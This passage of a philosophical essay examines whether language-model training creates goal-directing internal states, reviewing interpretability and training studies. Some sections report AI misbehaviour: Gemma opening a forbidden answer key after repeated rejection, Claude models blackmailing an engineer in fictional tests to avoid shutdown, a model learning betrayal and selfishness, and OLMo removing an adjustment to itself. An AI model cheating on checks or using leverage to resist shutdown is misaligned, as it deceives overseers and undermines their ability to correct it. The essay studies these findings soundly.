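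All this concerns a model's internal states. Its outputs don't affect later text during pretraining, because teacher forcing takes each next input from the training text. Hanna and Ameisen, drawing on Bachmann and Nagarajan, suggest that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan. If a model puts most of its probability on "a" before "accountant", it is penalized only for that error, because it then receives "an" as its next input and can still predict "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen think models trained by reinforcement learning on their own outputs may face more pressure to plan, because those models have to continue from their mistakes.

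A base model presumably learns to prepare for rhymes because poets do. A poet who means to end a line on "light" is more likely to write "golden" earlier in the line, so a state that anticipates "light" also helps to predict "golden". Pretraining rewards the model for recognising this connection in other people's verse, and would do so even if writing "golden" made it no easier for the model itself to get to "light".

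### Representing an author's goals

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas proposed that a model predicting text sometimes forms partial representations of the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. He argued that these representations affect the model's output much as a writer's state of mind affects what they write.

Andreas illustrated the idea with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article contains ten propositions by a single author, whose type is not stated. He trained a small network to predict the text of 10,000 articles. After five tokens, a linear probe could identify the author's type from the network's activations with 98 per cent accuracy. When he set the network's initial state to the average for one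 type of author, 89 per cent of the propositions it wrote were ones that type believed.

In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without seeing the star ratings. One of its 4,096 neurons came to track whether a review was favourable, and its activity predicted the ratings of separate film reviews with 92 per cent accuracy. When the researchers fixed this neuron at a high or low value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews. The network had received no preference tuning or reward, so this is clear evidence that prediction alone can produce a state that controls the aim of a whole passage.

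Controlling a passage in this way is still different from having the author's goal. A ghostwriter's belief that a politician wants lower taxes affects nearly every sentence of the newspaper column she writes for him, but she may want higher taxes herself. During pretraining, the sentiment neuron is like her belief. If it registers a happy customer and the review turns into a complaint, training changes the network and leaves the review as it is.

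The ghostwriter also intends to produce a column, which is why she uses her belief to write. A base model may have nothing that corresponds to this intention. The sampling software turns the model's predictions into text, just as a robot arm turns predicted movements into actual ones.

Once the model is generating, however, there is no customer whose opinion the neuron could represent correctly or incorrectly. Andreas's definitions of belief and desire still apply. He defines a belief as a part of an agent's state that carries a lot of information about what the agent has observed, and a desire as a part that is independent of those observations but carries a lot of information about the agent's actions. By these definitions, the neuron is like a belief when the network reads a review and like a desire when a researcher fixes its value. In ordinary sampling it is in between, because a few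 favourable words, perhaps chosen by chance, activate the neuron, which then makes further favourable words more likely.

Andreas doesn't conclude that the whole model has intentions. He denies that the encyclopedia network is an agent with something to communicate, because its articles contradict one another. His definitions also leave out history, whereas on a selected-effects view the neuron keeps the function that training gave it, registering the attitude of an existing reviewer. When the network generates text, the neuron might represent the attitude of a fictional reviewer, or misrepresent the reviewer as real.

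### Five marks of intention

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, assesses some of the same states in a preprint called "Intention-like representations in language models?". Williams sets out the argument in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams* episode, using five features that philosophers associate with intentions:

- **Directive function.** An intention to put beer in the fridge is supposed to get the beer there.
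- **Distality.** People can intend to click their fingers now or to retire in 30 years.
- **Abstraction.** An intention can specify every step of a dance, or leave almost everything open, like an intention to get a well-paid job.
- **Commitment.** An intention settles on one option among several and tends to stay in place.
- **Planning.** An intention leads a person to look for means and rules out plans that conflict with it.

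Williams applies these to two kinds of state, output features and function vectors. An output feature, such as the rabbit feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku, promotes a particular output. Todd and colleagues identified function vectors by giving models examples of a task. After "rich, poor, young, old, big, small, up", a model will write "down". The researchers extracted a pattern of activation associated with giving opposites. When they added it while a model processed the single word "common", the model wrote "rare". They worked largely with GPT-J, a base model, so function vectors bear more directly on pretraining than the rabbit feature does.

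The result is "mixed", according to the abstract on PhilPeople. Williams finds the case for distality and abstraction fairly strong. The rabbit feature is also good evidence of planning, since it affects the words leading up to the rhyme. The case for commitment is the weakest, because features for "habit" and "grab it" were active alongside the one for "rabbit", and all of them influenced the line. In ten runs, the model might end on "rabbit" most of the time and on another word in the rest.

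The two-stage thesis doesn't require intentions, so a lack of commitment to one ending doesn't rule out directive states. Desires are directive too, and people often have conflicting ones. But we would also expect a forecast to include several possible endings with different strengths. A forecaster who thinks "rabbit" is likely and "habit" is possible should represent both.

A state that causes a model to do something has a directive function in the causal-role sense, but this is not enough to give it one in the selected-effects sense. After next-token training, a state's ability to direct output may be a side effect of its usefulness for prediction. Williams therefore suggests that, depending on how they were trained, some language models might have states with directive functions in the selected-effects sense, while others have them only in the causal-role sense. This is very close to the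 two-stage thesis, although Williams raises it as a possible complication and does not defend it as a theory of training.

Williams adds that the same state may have different roles at different times. While a model processes a long prompt, it isn't generating anything, so an active function vector might only describe the task the prompt presents. When the model starts to write, the same vector might direct it to carry out that task.

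### A forecast that the model makes true

The rhyme states in base models clearly pass one of the tests for directive content, because the rest of the network uses them. They also do fairly well on the test of varied means, since a single rhyme can lead to different words after different openings. Similarly, the function vector for opposites produces "down" in one case and "rare" in another. A harder test would be to insert an awkward word halfway through a line and see whether a base model changes the rest of the line to reach the same rhyme.

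The difficult test is what training selected a state to bring about. During pretraining, the rhyme state helped when the poet's line ended in "light", but it did not cause the line to end that way. By Shea's conditions, the state describes the line as ending in "light". The function vector similarly describes a text as pairing words with their opposites. When the model generates text, these descriptions work like Decision Transformer's forecasts of reward, which the network's own actions help to make true. On this deflationary reading, pretraining produces very capable descriptions, and the sampling software lets them direct the generated text.

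One could reply, correctly, that in pretraining the rhyme state caused a later part of the network to make "light" more probable, and that training strengthened the state for doing so. But this gives the state only the thin directive content that the Canberra state also has. If the simplest representations are all pushmi-pullyus, both states have a directive side for that reason, and preparing for a rhyme doesn't contribute to it.

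A stronger reply does not rely on training history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that functions come from deployment. If so, a greetings-card company could give the rhyme state a directive function just by using a base model to write its verses. On this view, or on the view that a causal role is enough for a function, pretraining alone can produce directive states.

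For those who hold that functions come from selection, the deflationary reading fits the present evidence better. Researchers could also test it, because it implies that a base model should prepare for rhymes as poets do, without allowing for its own weaknesses. Suppose poets easily rhyme certain words that the model usually fails to rhyme. A base model that writes both lines of a couplet should end its first lines on these words about as often as poets do, because pretraining never made it finish a couplet it had started badly. If it avoided them more than poets do, that would be hard to explain on the deflationary reading. If it began to avoid them only after training that rewarded complete couplets, that would be good evidence that reward had added something.

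## What reward training changes inside a model

Reward training might change a model's behavior by building a new internal state that guides its output, or by connecting a state left over from pretraining to a new cause or a new response. Similarly, an electrician can automate a house's heating by installing a thermostat or by wiring the thermometer already on the wall to the boiler. Once wired, the thermometer begins to control the heating but still registers the temperature as before.

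Most of the evidence so far suggests that reward training rewires a model's existing states. This is compatible with the two-stage thesis, because an existing state can acquire a directive function if training keeps it because of a new effect it has. But several of these studies found much the same rewiring after training without reward.

### A maze made of emoji

When developers reward a model for writing insecure code, the bad associations that insecure code has in the model's training text also influence the model. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) avoided such associations by training several language models in a maze whose tiles were card index, triangular ruler and receipt emoji. At each step the model moved in one of four directions. One kind of tile brought a reward, another a punishment, and the third neither.

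The researchers took a model trained with reinforcement learning, averaged its activations for moves that led to the rewarded tile, and subtracted the average for the other moves to get a vector. They made a second vector in the same way for the punished tile. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions. Part of this opposition is automatic, because the average subtracted for each vector includes the moves that define the other. But the opposition remained when the researchers compared each kind of move only with neutral ones.

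Han and colleagues then used the vectors in tasks unrelated to the maze. The punishment vector made words for failure and impossibility more likely, and it aligned with the model's representations of negative emotions. When the researchers added it to the activations, the model described its own state negatively, expressed less certainty, refused more requests and repeatedly abandoned its work to start again. The reward vector had the opposite effects. The axis between the two also tracked whether the model's answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions were correct, even among answers given with similar confidence. The researchers call this a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well things are going for the system relative to its goals, and do not claim that the system feels anything.

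The results held when the emoji were swapped, so the ruler emoji was not the cause. They also held across model families and sizes, reinforcement learning algorithms, and models with and without instruction tuning.

Vectors from a maze-trained model had the same effects on models that had not been trained on the maze, including models with only pretraining. But in models without maze training, moves towards the future reward tile did not activate the axis. The state and its influence on behaviour therefore existed before maze training, which gave the state a new cause. The conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, accordingly places the representation in the base model.

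In the other comparison, supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, and the effects largely persisted. A model can apparently learn to link a tile with things going well from examples of good moves, without being rewarded for its own moves. The study is therefore evidence about what reward training recruits, but it doesn't show that reward is necessary to recruit it.

Steering also shows the effects of artificially strengthening a state, which may differ from the state's normal effects. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, looked for natural effects in Gemma 3 27B by repeatedly rejecting its answers. After seven rejections the model broke rules in 65 per cent of test cases, compared with 49 per cent after seven neutral replies. Nearly all of the increase came from the model opening an answer key it had been told not to read. Internal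 signs of frustration and desperation predicted which conversations would end this way. But steering the model towards desperation lowered rule-breaking by 4 percentage points, about as much as steering in a random direction did. The steering was weak, so this is only slight evidence against a causal role for desperation.

### A report, an evaluation or an instruction

The content of the punishment state could be "this is going badly", "this is bad" or "stop doing this". Butlin summarises a similar dispute among philosophers about pain and pleasure. Evaluativists think a pleasant experience represents something as good, and imperativists think it amounts to a command for more. He leaves the dispute open and asks what a state must do to count as evaluating something. It has to motivate a suitable action towards that thing, such as continuing or withdrawing, and it might also have to track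 how good or bad the thing is. For example, someone who turns left at a junction purely out of habit has not evaluated the junction.

The welfare axis tracks fairly well, since it responds differently to correct and incorrect answers. Its effects on action are harder to interpret. By Shea's conditions, the state is descriptive if it helps because things are going badly, and directive if it helps because it makes the model change course. It could meet both conditions, like the hen's call.

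The variety of the state's effects favours reading it as a description. A person who believes her work is going badly may start again, turn down a further request, hedge her conclusions or complain when a friend asks how it is going. Her belief explains all of these actions, but they share no purpose. A directive state should lead to different behaviours that reach the same outcome, and it is hard to name an outcome that restarting a sum and describing oneself gloomily would both serve.

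The state's origin also suggests that its role is descriptive. Pretraining text contains many people who fail and then apologise, give up or try again. A state that represents failure would help predict what they write next without causing the failure. Reward in the maze could have given the state another function if activating it helped the model choose better tiles. Steering the model in unrelated tasks does not settle whether it did.

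### When a model begins to choose by what is good

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether positive or negative internal states affect a model's choices and when in training they start to. They calculated a vector for valence, meaning how positive or negative a state is, from passages describing states such as contentment and dread. A model then wrote about two zones with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, visiting each six times before choosing which one to continue in.

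If researchers steer the model while it writes, it may choose a zone because its description is nicer. So in one version they had the model write everything without steering, then ran the finished text through it again and added the vector only during the passages about one zone. The words were identical in every condition, and the steering was off when the model chose. The more positive the steering had been, the more the model still favoured that zone. The effect was robust in five of seven models.

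Further variations suggest that the state describes the zone. When Berg and Kaiser asked which zone the model would avoid, the effect reversed. A record that Zone K7 is pleasant would explain this, because it is relevant to both questions, but a command to go there would not. In another variation, the passages described visits by a woman called Maya. Steering during her visits moved the model's own choice about as much as steering during its own visits. It also moved the model's prediction of what a third person, who had never been to either zone, would choose.

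Berg and Kaiser then gave the same transcripts to four versions of OLMo-2-32B from successive points in its training. The valence vectors of the four versions were nearly parallel, so the representation hardly changed after pretraining. But its influence on choice was almost absent in the base model, grew somewhat with instruction tuning and reached nearly its full size during direct preference optimisation. The last stage, which used task rewards, reduced this influence slightly.

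This is unusually good evidence that post-training can make a model use a representation it already had in a new way. The only stage that rewarded the model for its own outputs did not strengthen anything, so the evidence fits the two-stage thesis only if direct preference optimisation counts as reward training.

The base model also showed only a weak preference for a zone when its description made it sound plainly nicer. Preference tuning may therefore have taught the model a general habit of picking the better place when asked to choose, whether its information comes from the valence state, the descriptions or some other source.

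One result looks more directive. Berg and Kaiser told the tuned OLMo model that they had applied an unspecified "adjustment" to it, and gave it a tool for clearing the adjustment. Under strong negative steering, the model used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns, compared with about 7 per cent under steering in random directions and 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering. It did not reliably seek out positive steering. A state that leads a system to remove it has something like the role of pain. But the model could also read its own text as it became gloomy, and a description of something having gone wrong is also a reason to use the tool. The model had only one way to clear the adjustment, so the experiment could not show whether it would pursue the same result in other ways.

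### The word "Wait"

Reasoning models often break off in the middle of a solution, write "Wait" and try something else. This habit, called backtracking, accounts for a good part of their advantage over base models. Jake Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for its origin in a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. (Jake Ward is not the philosopher whose account of directive representation came up earlier.)

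They took 300 of this model's solutions and had another model mark where backtracking occurred. They then ran the solutions through the original base model and recorded its activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, roughly at the start of the preceding sentence. Subtracting the average activation elsewhere gave a vector computed entirely from the base model's activations.

Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack much more, but adding it to the base model had no effect. A vector taken from the reasoning model did not make the base model backtrack either. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The base vector probably represents something that comes before the decision to backtrack, such as doubt about the last step, because it did not work by directly raising the probability of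 "Wait".

Here, training seems to have given an existing state a new effect, as the electrician does with the thermometer, rather than a new cause, as in the emoji maze. On Millikan's theory, this can change the state's content even if its pattern of activation stays the same, because content depends on how the state's consumer uses it. A state that had only described a step as doubtful could come to direct the model to reconsider that step.

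Jake Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model, and random noise also made it write "Wait" more often, though less than the direction did. The direction was active in much of the model's ordinary text, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive. The researchers therefore treat the direction as one of several signals that contribute to backtracking.

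The more important limit for the two-stage thesis is that DeepSeek made that model by training Llama on solutions R1 had written, so it learned to match text, like Butlin's mimic. Backtracking presumably survived in R1 because it led to correct answers, but the new connection survived in the smaller model because it made "Wait" more probable where R1 had written it. On a selected-effects view, the connection's function in the smaller model is therefore to match R1's text.

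Reasoning may require adding very little to a model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes earlier work by Sinii and colleagues, who trained vectors to add to a model's activations and matched the performance of fully fine-tuned models. If reward trained such a vector, its function is presumably to produce correct answers. But it is a poor directive representation because it helps with every problem in the same way, as balance helps someone throw a ball, and does not specify any particular answer or step.

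### Goals in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for internal states with more specific functions. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, move one square at a time towards a goal in grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. Some grids were open and others were full of walls, and the model saw the whole grid as text.

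The model's moves were optimal 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model can thus reach a goal by different routes when circumstances change, as the philosopher Ward's account requires. However, Ward's account applies to a single internal state, and these results are about the whole system.

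Even when a grid contained a key but no door, making the key useless, the model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of the model's mistaken moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, in which case an association from training competed with the goal in the prompt.

The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before it began to reason. The better probe identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. A linear probe did much worse, at 39.1 per cent on one grid size. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been optimal on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model often moved sensibly given a mistaken picture of the grid, like a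 person who takes a wrong turn because of a bad map. But some of the agreement must be luck, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves are often equally good.

Another probe predicted the model's upcoming moves. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Before reasoning, it got all of the next five moves right 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing. The accuracy of the reconstructed map fell from 75 to 60 per cent during reasoning. The model's activations seem to shift during reasoning from encoding where things are towards encoding what to do next.

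The map, including the part that represents the goal, is a good candidate for descriptive content because the model does not decide where the goal is. The states that predict moves are candidates for directive content, but as noted earlier, a state can predict a model's output without causing it. When the researchers replaced activations with those from a different grid, the model's moves changed only if they replaced them in every layer at once, at the tokens for the grid or just before the move. Changing a single layer at the positions they had probed had no effect. The study therefore shows that the model contains information about plans, but not that any one state directs it to the goal. The study also had no base model for comparison, so we don't know which stage of training produced these states.

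### Calibration

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days when she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. If pretraining gives a model's output probabilities the function of matching how texts continue, base models should be well calibrated too. Further training for some other purpose might then make them less well calibrated.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's confidence in whole answers matches its accuracy. They asked a model each question 50 times and grouped the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one. They measured the model's confidence as the share of answers in the largest group. Across more than 650 experiments, base models that answered without reasoning first were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters.

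Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the prediction loss, which is lowest when probabilities match frequencies. If a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on questions where that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time, it can reduce its loss by lowering the probability. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They then assume that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn, which requires the model to predict roughly what it will answer before it writes the first word.

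Preference tuning does not use this loss, and it often damages calibration. In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, the base and instruction-tuned versions were reasonably well calibrated, but the version trained with direct preference optimisation was significantly worse. Training on task rewards can also damage calibration. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with a reward for correct answers raised its calibration error from 0.312 to 0.362. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracked confident errors across successive training stages and found 13.7 times as many in the final Llama-based model as in its base model.

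After reward training, a model's output probabilities are in some ways more like decisions than forecasts. A model that maximises a reward for correct answers will always give the answer it rates most likely to be correct. Its confidence by Nakkiran's measure would then be 100 per cent, even if a state inside the model still represented uncertainty. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports earlier findings that the confidence instruction-tuned models express in words is better calibrated than their token probabilities, so information about uncertainty can evidently survive when the output probabilities no longer carry it.

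But poor calibration is a bad test of whether a state directs. A thermometer that always reads five degrees too high gives no instructions. Training can also separate calibration from reward in both directions:

- Base models lose calibration without any further training if they reason before answering. On school mathematics, a base model's most common answer was almost always right, but it gave that answer far less than 100 per cent of the time. The model was underconfident, and its weights had not changed.
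- Training without reward can damage calibration. The same review of earlier findings names instruction tuning and synthetic data as main causes, which is at odds with the Mistral result.
- Reward can favour calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes training in which the model states its confidence along with its answer. The reward, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets it out, is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that number and the stated confidence. A model that is right 60 per cent of the time earns 0.36 on average if it says 0.6, and only 0.20 if it claims to be certain.

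In the last case the stated confidence has to match how often the model is right, so the reward selects for a description. The standard reward may fail to do this partly because it has no better-calibrated attempts to strengthen. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that nearly all of a base model's sampled attempts ended in a highly confident decision. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) restored well-calibrated confidence in a reinforcement-trained Qwen3 model by training it further on examples (supervised fine-tuning). Reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation on the same data did not restore it.

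Calibration therefore shows whether training selected a model's probabilities for matching frequencies or for maximising reward, but not whether any state inside the model has acquired directive content.

### Changing conduct without reward

Training a model only to predict text can change what it chooses to do, which suggests that reward is not the only source of action-guiding states. In *Language Models Can Articulate Their Implicit Goals*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on examples of a consistent policy, such as preferring the riskier of two options. When asked about itself, a model trained on risky choices would say that it takes risky options, even though the training examples contained no such descriptions. Models could also learn separate policies for different characters and report each correctly.

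This training made recorded choices more probable without playing out any of the gambles. A single state representing the speaker as fond of risk would help the model predict those choices and would also explain its self-description, much as a novelist who knows that a character is reckless can write both what she does and how she describes herself. That state would describe the speaker and also shape the model's choices. However, the experiment did not look inside the models, so training may instead have changed how they choose, with a separate process detecting the change.

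Anthropic has used similar training to change more serious behaviour. In earlier tests built on fictional dilemmas, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways to prevent this, including training Claude on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This combination cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, according to an annotated translation of *Teaching Claude Why*.

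Explanations also made a difference when models were trained on example responses. *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, a summary of the research, reports that training on good responses to a test dilemma lowered the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 per cent. When the same responses included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3 per cent. About 3 million tokens of advice to people facing their own dilemmas worked as well as some 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever blackmailed anyone after training on close copies of the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved much more often than later models.

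Stories and documents can therefore change what a model does across a range of situations. They may give the model a better description of the character it is supposed to be, so that it continues the text as that character would. They may also build internal states that steer it away from harm by whatever means the situation allows. The blackmail rates are consistent with both explanations.

Selection history at least limits what function these changes could have. Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on 6,000 of its own correct solutions to school mathematics problems, rewritten with a neutral commentary, and 1,500 examples of finding and fixing a mistake. In the conversations with seven rejections, the original model broke rules 65 per cent of the time and the fine-tuned model 48 per cent. The training contained no forbidden answer keys, so whatever changed inside Gemma cannot have persisted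 because it prevented cheating. On a selected-effects view, the reduction in cheating is real but is a side effect of that change, like the noise of the heart.

Some effects of reward training also have no function, in that they don't help earn the reward. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings in repeated games of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. In this game a player can gain by betraying a partner who cooperates, and the model learned to betray. It then also behaved more selfishly in the Dictator Game, where one player decides how to divide some money, although this selfishness contributed nothing to the winnings it had been rewarded for. A broad change in behavior is therefore not evidence of reward training, and even when reward causes one, most of the change may have no function.

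Later training could give such a change a function. The annotated translation reports that Claude's improvement from training on documents and stories persisted through reinforcement learning. On the modern-history view, a state that began as a description of a well-behaved AI acquired a directive function during reinforcement learning if it survived because it produced replies that earned rewards. It did not acquire that function if it survived merely because reinforcement learning did not change it.
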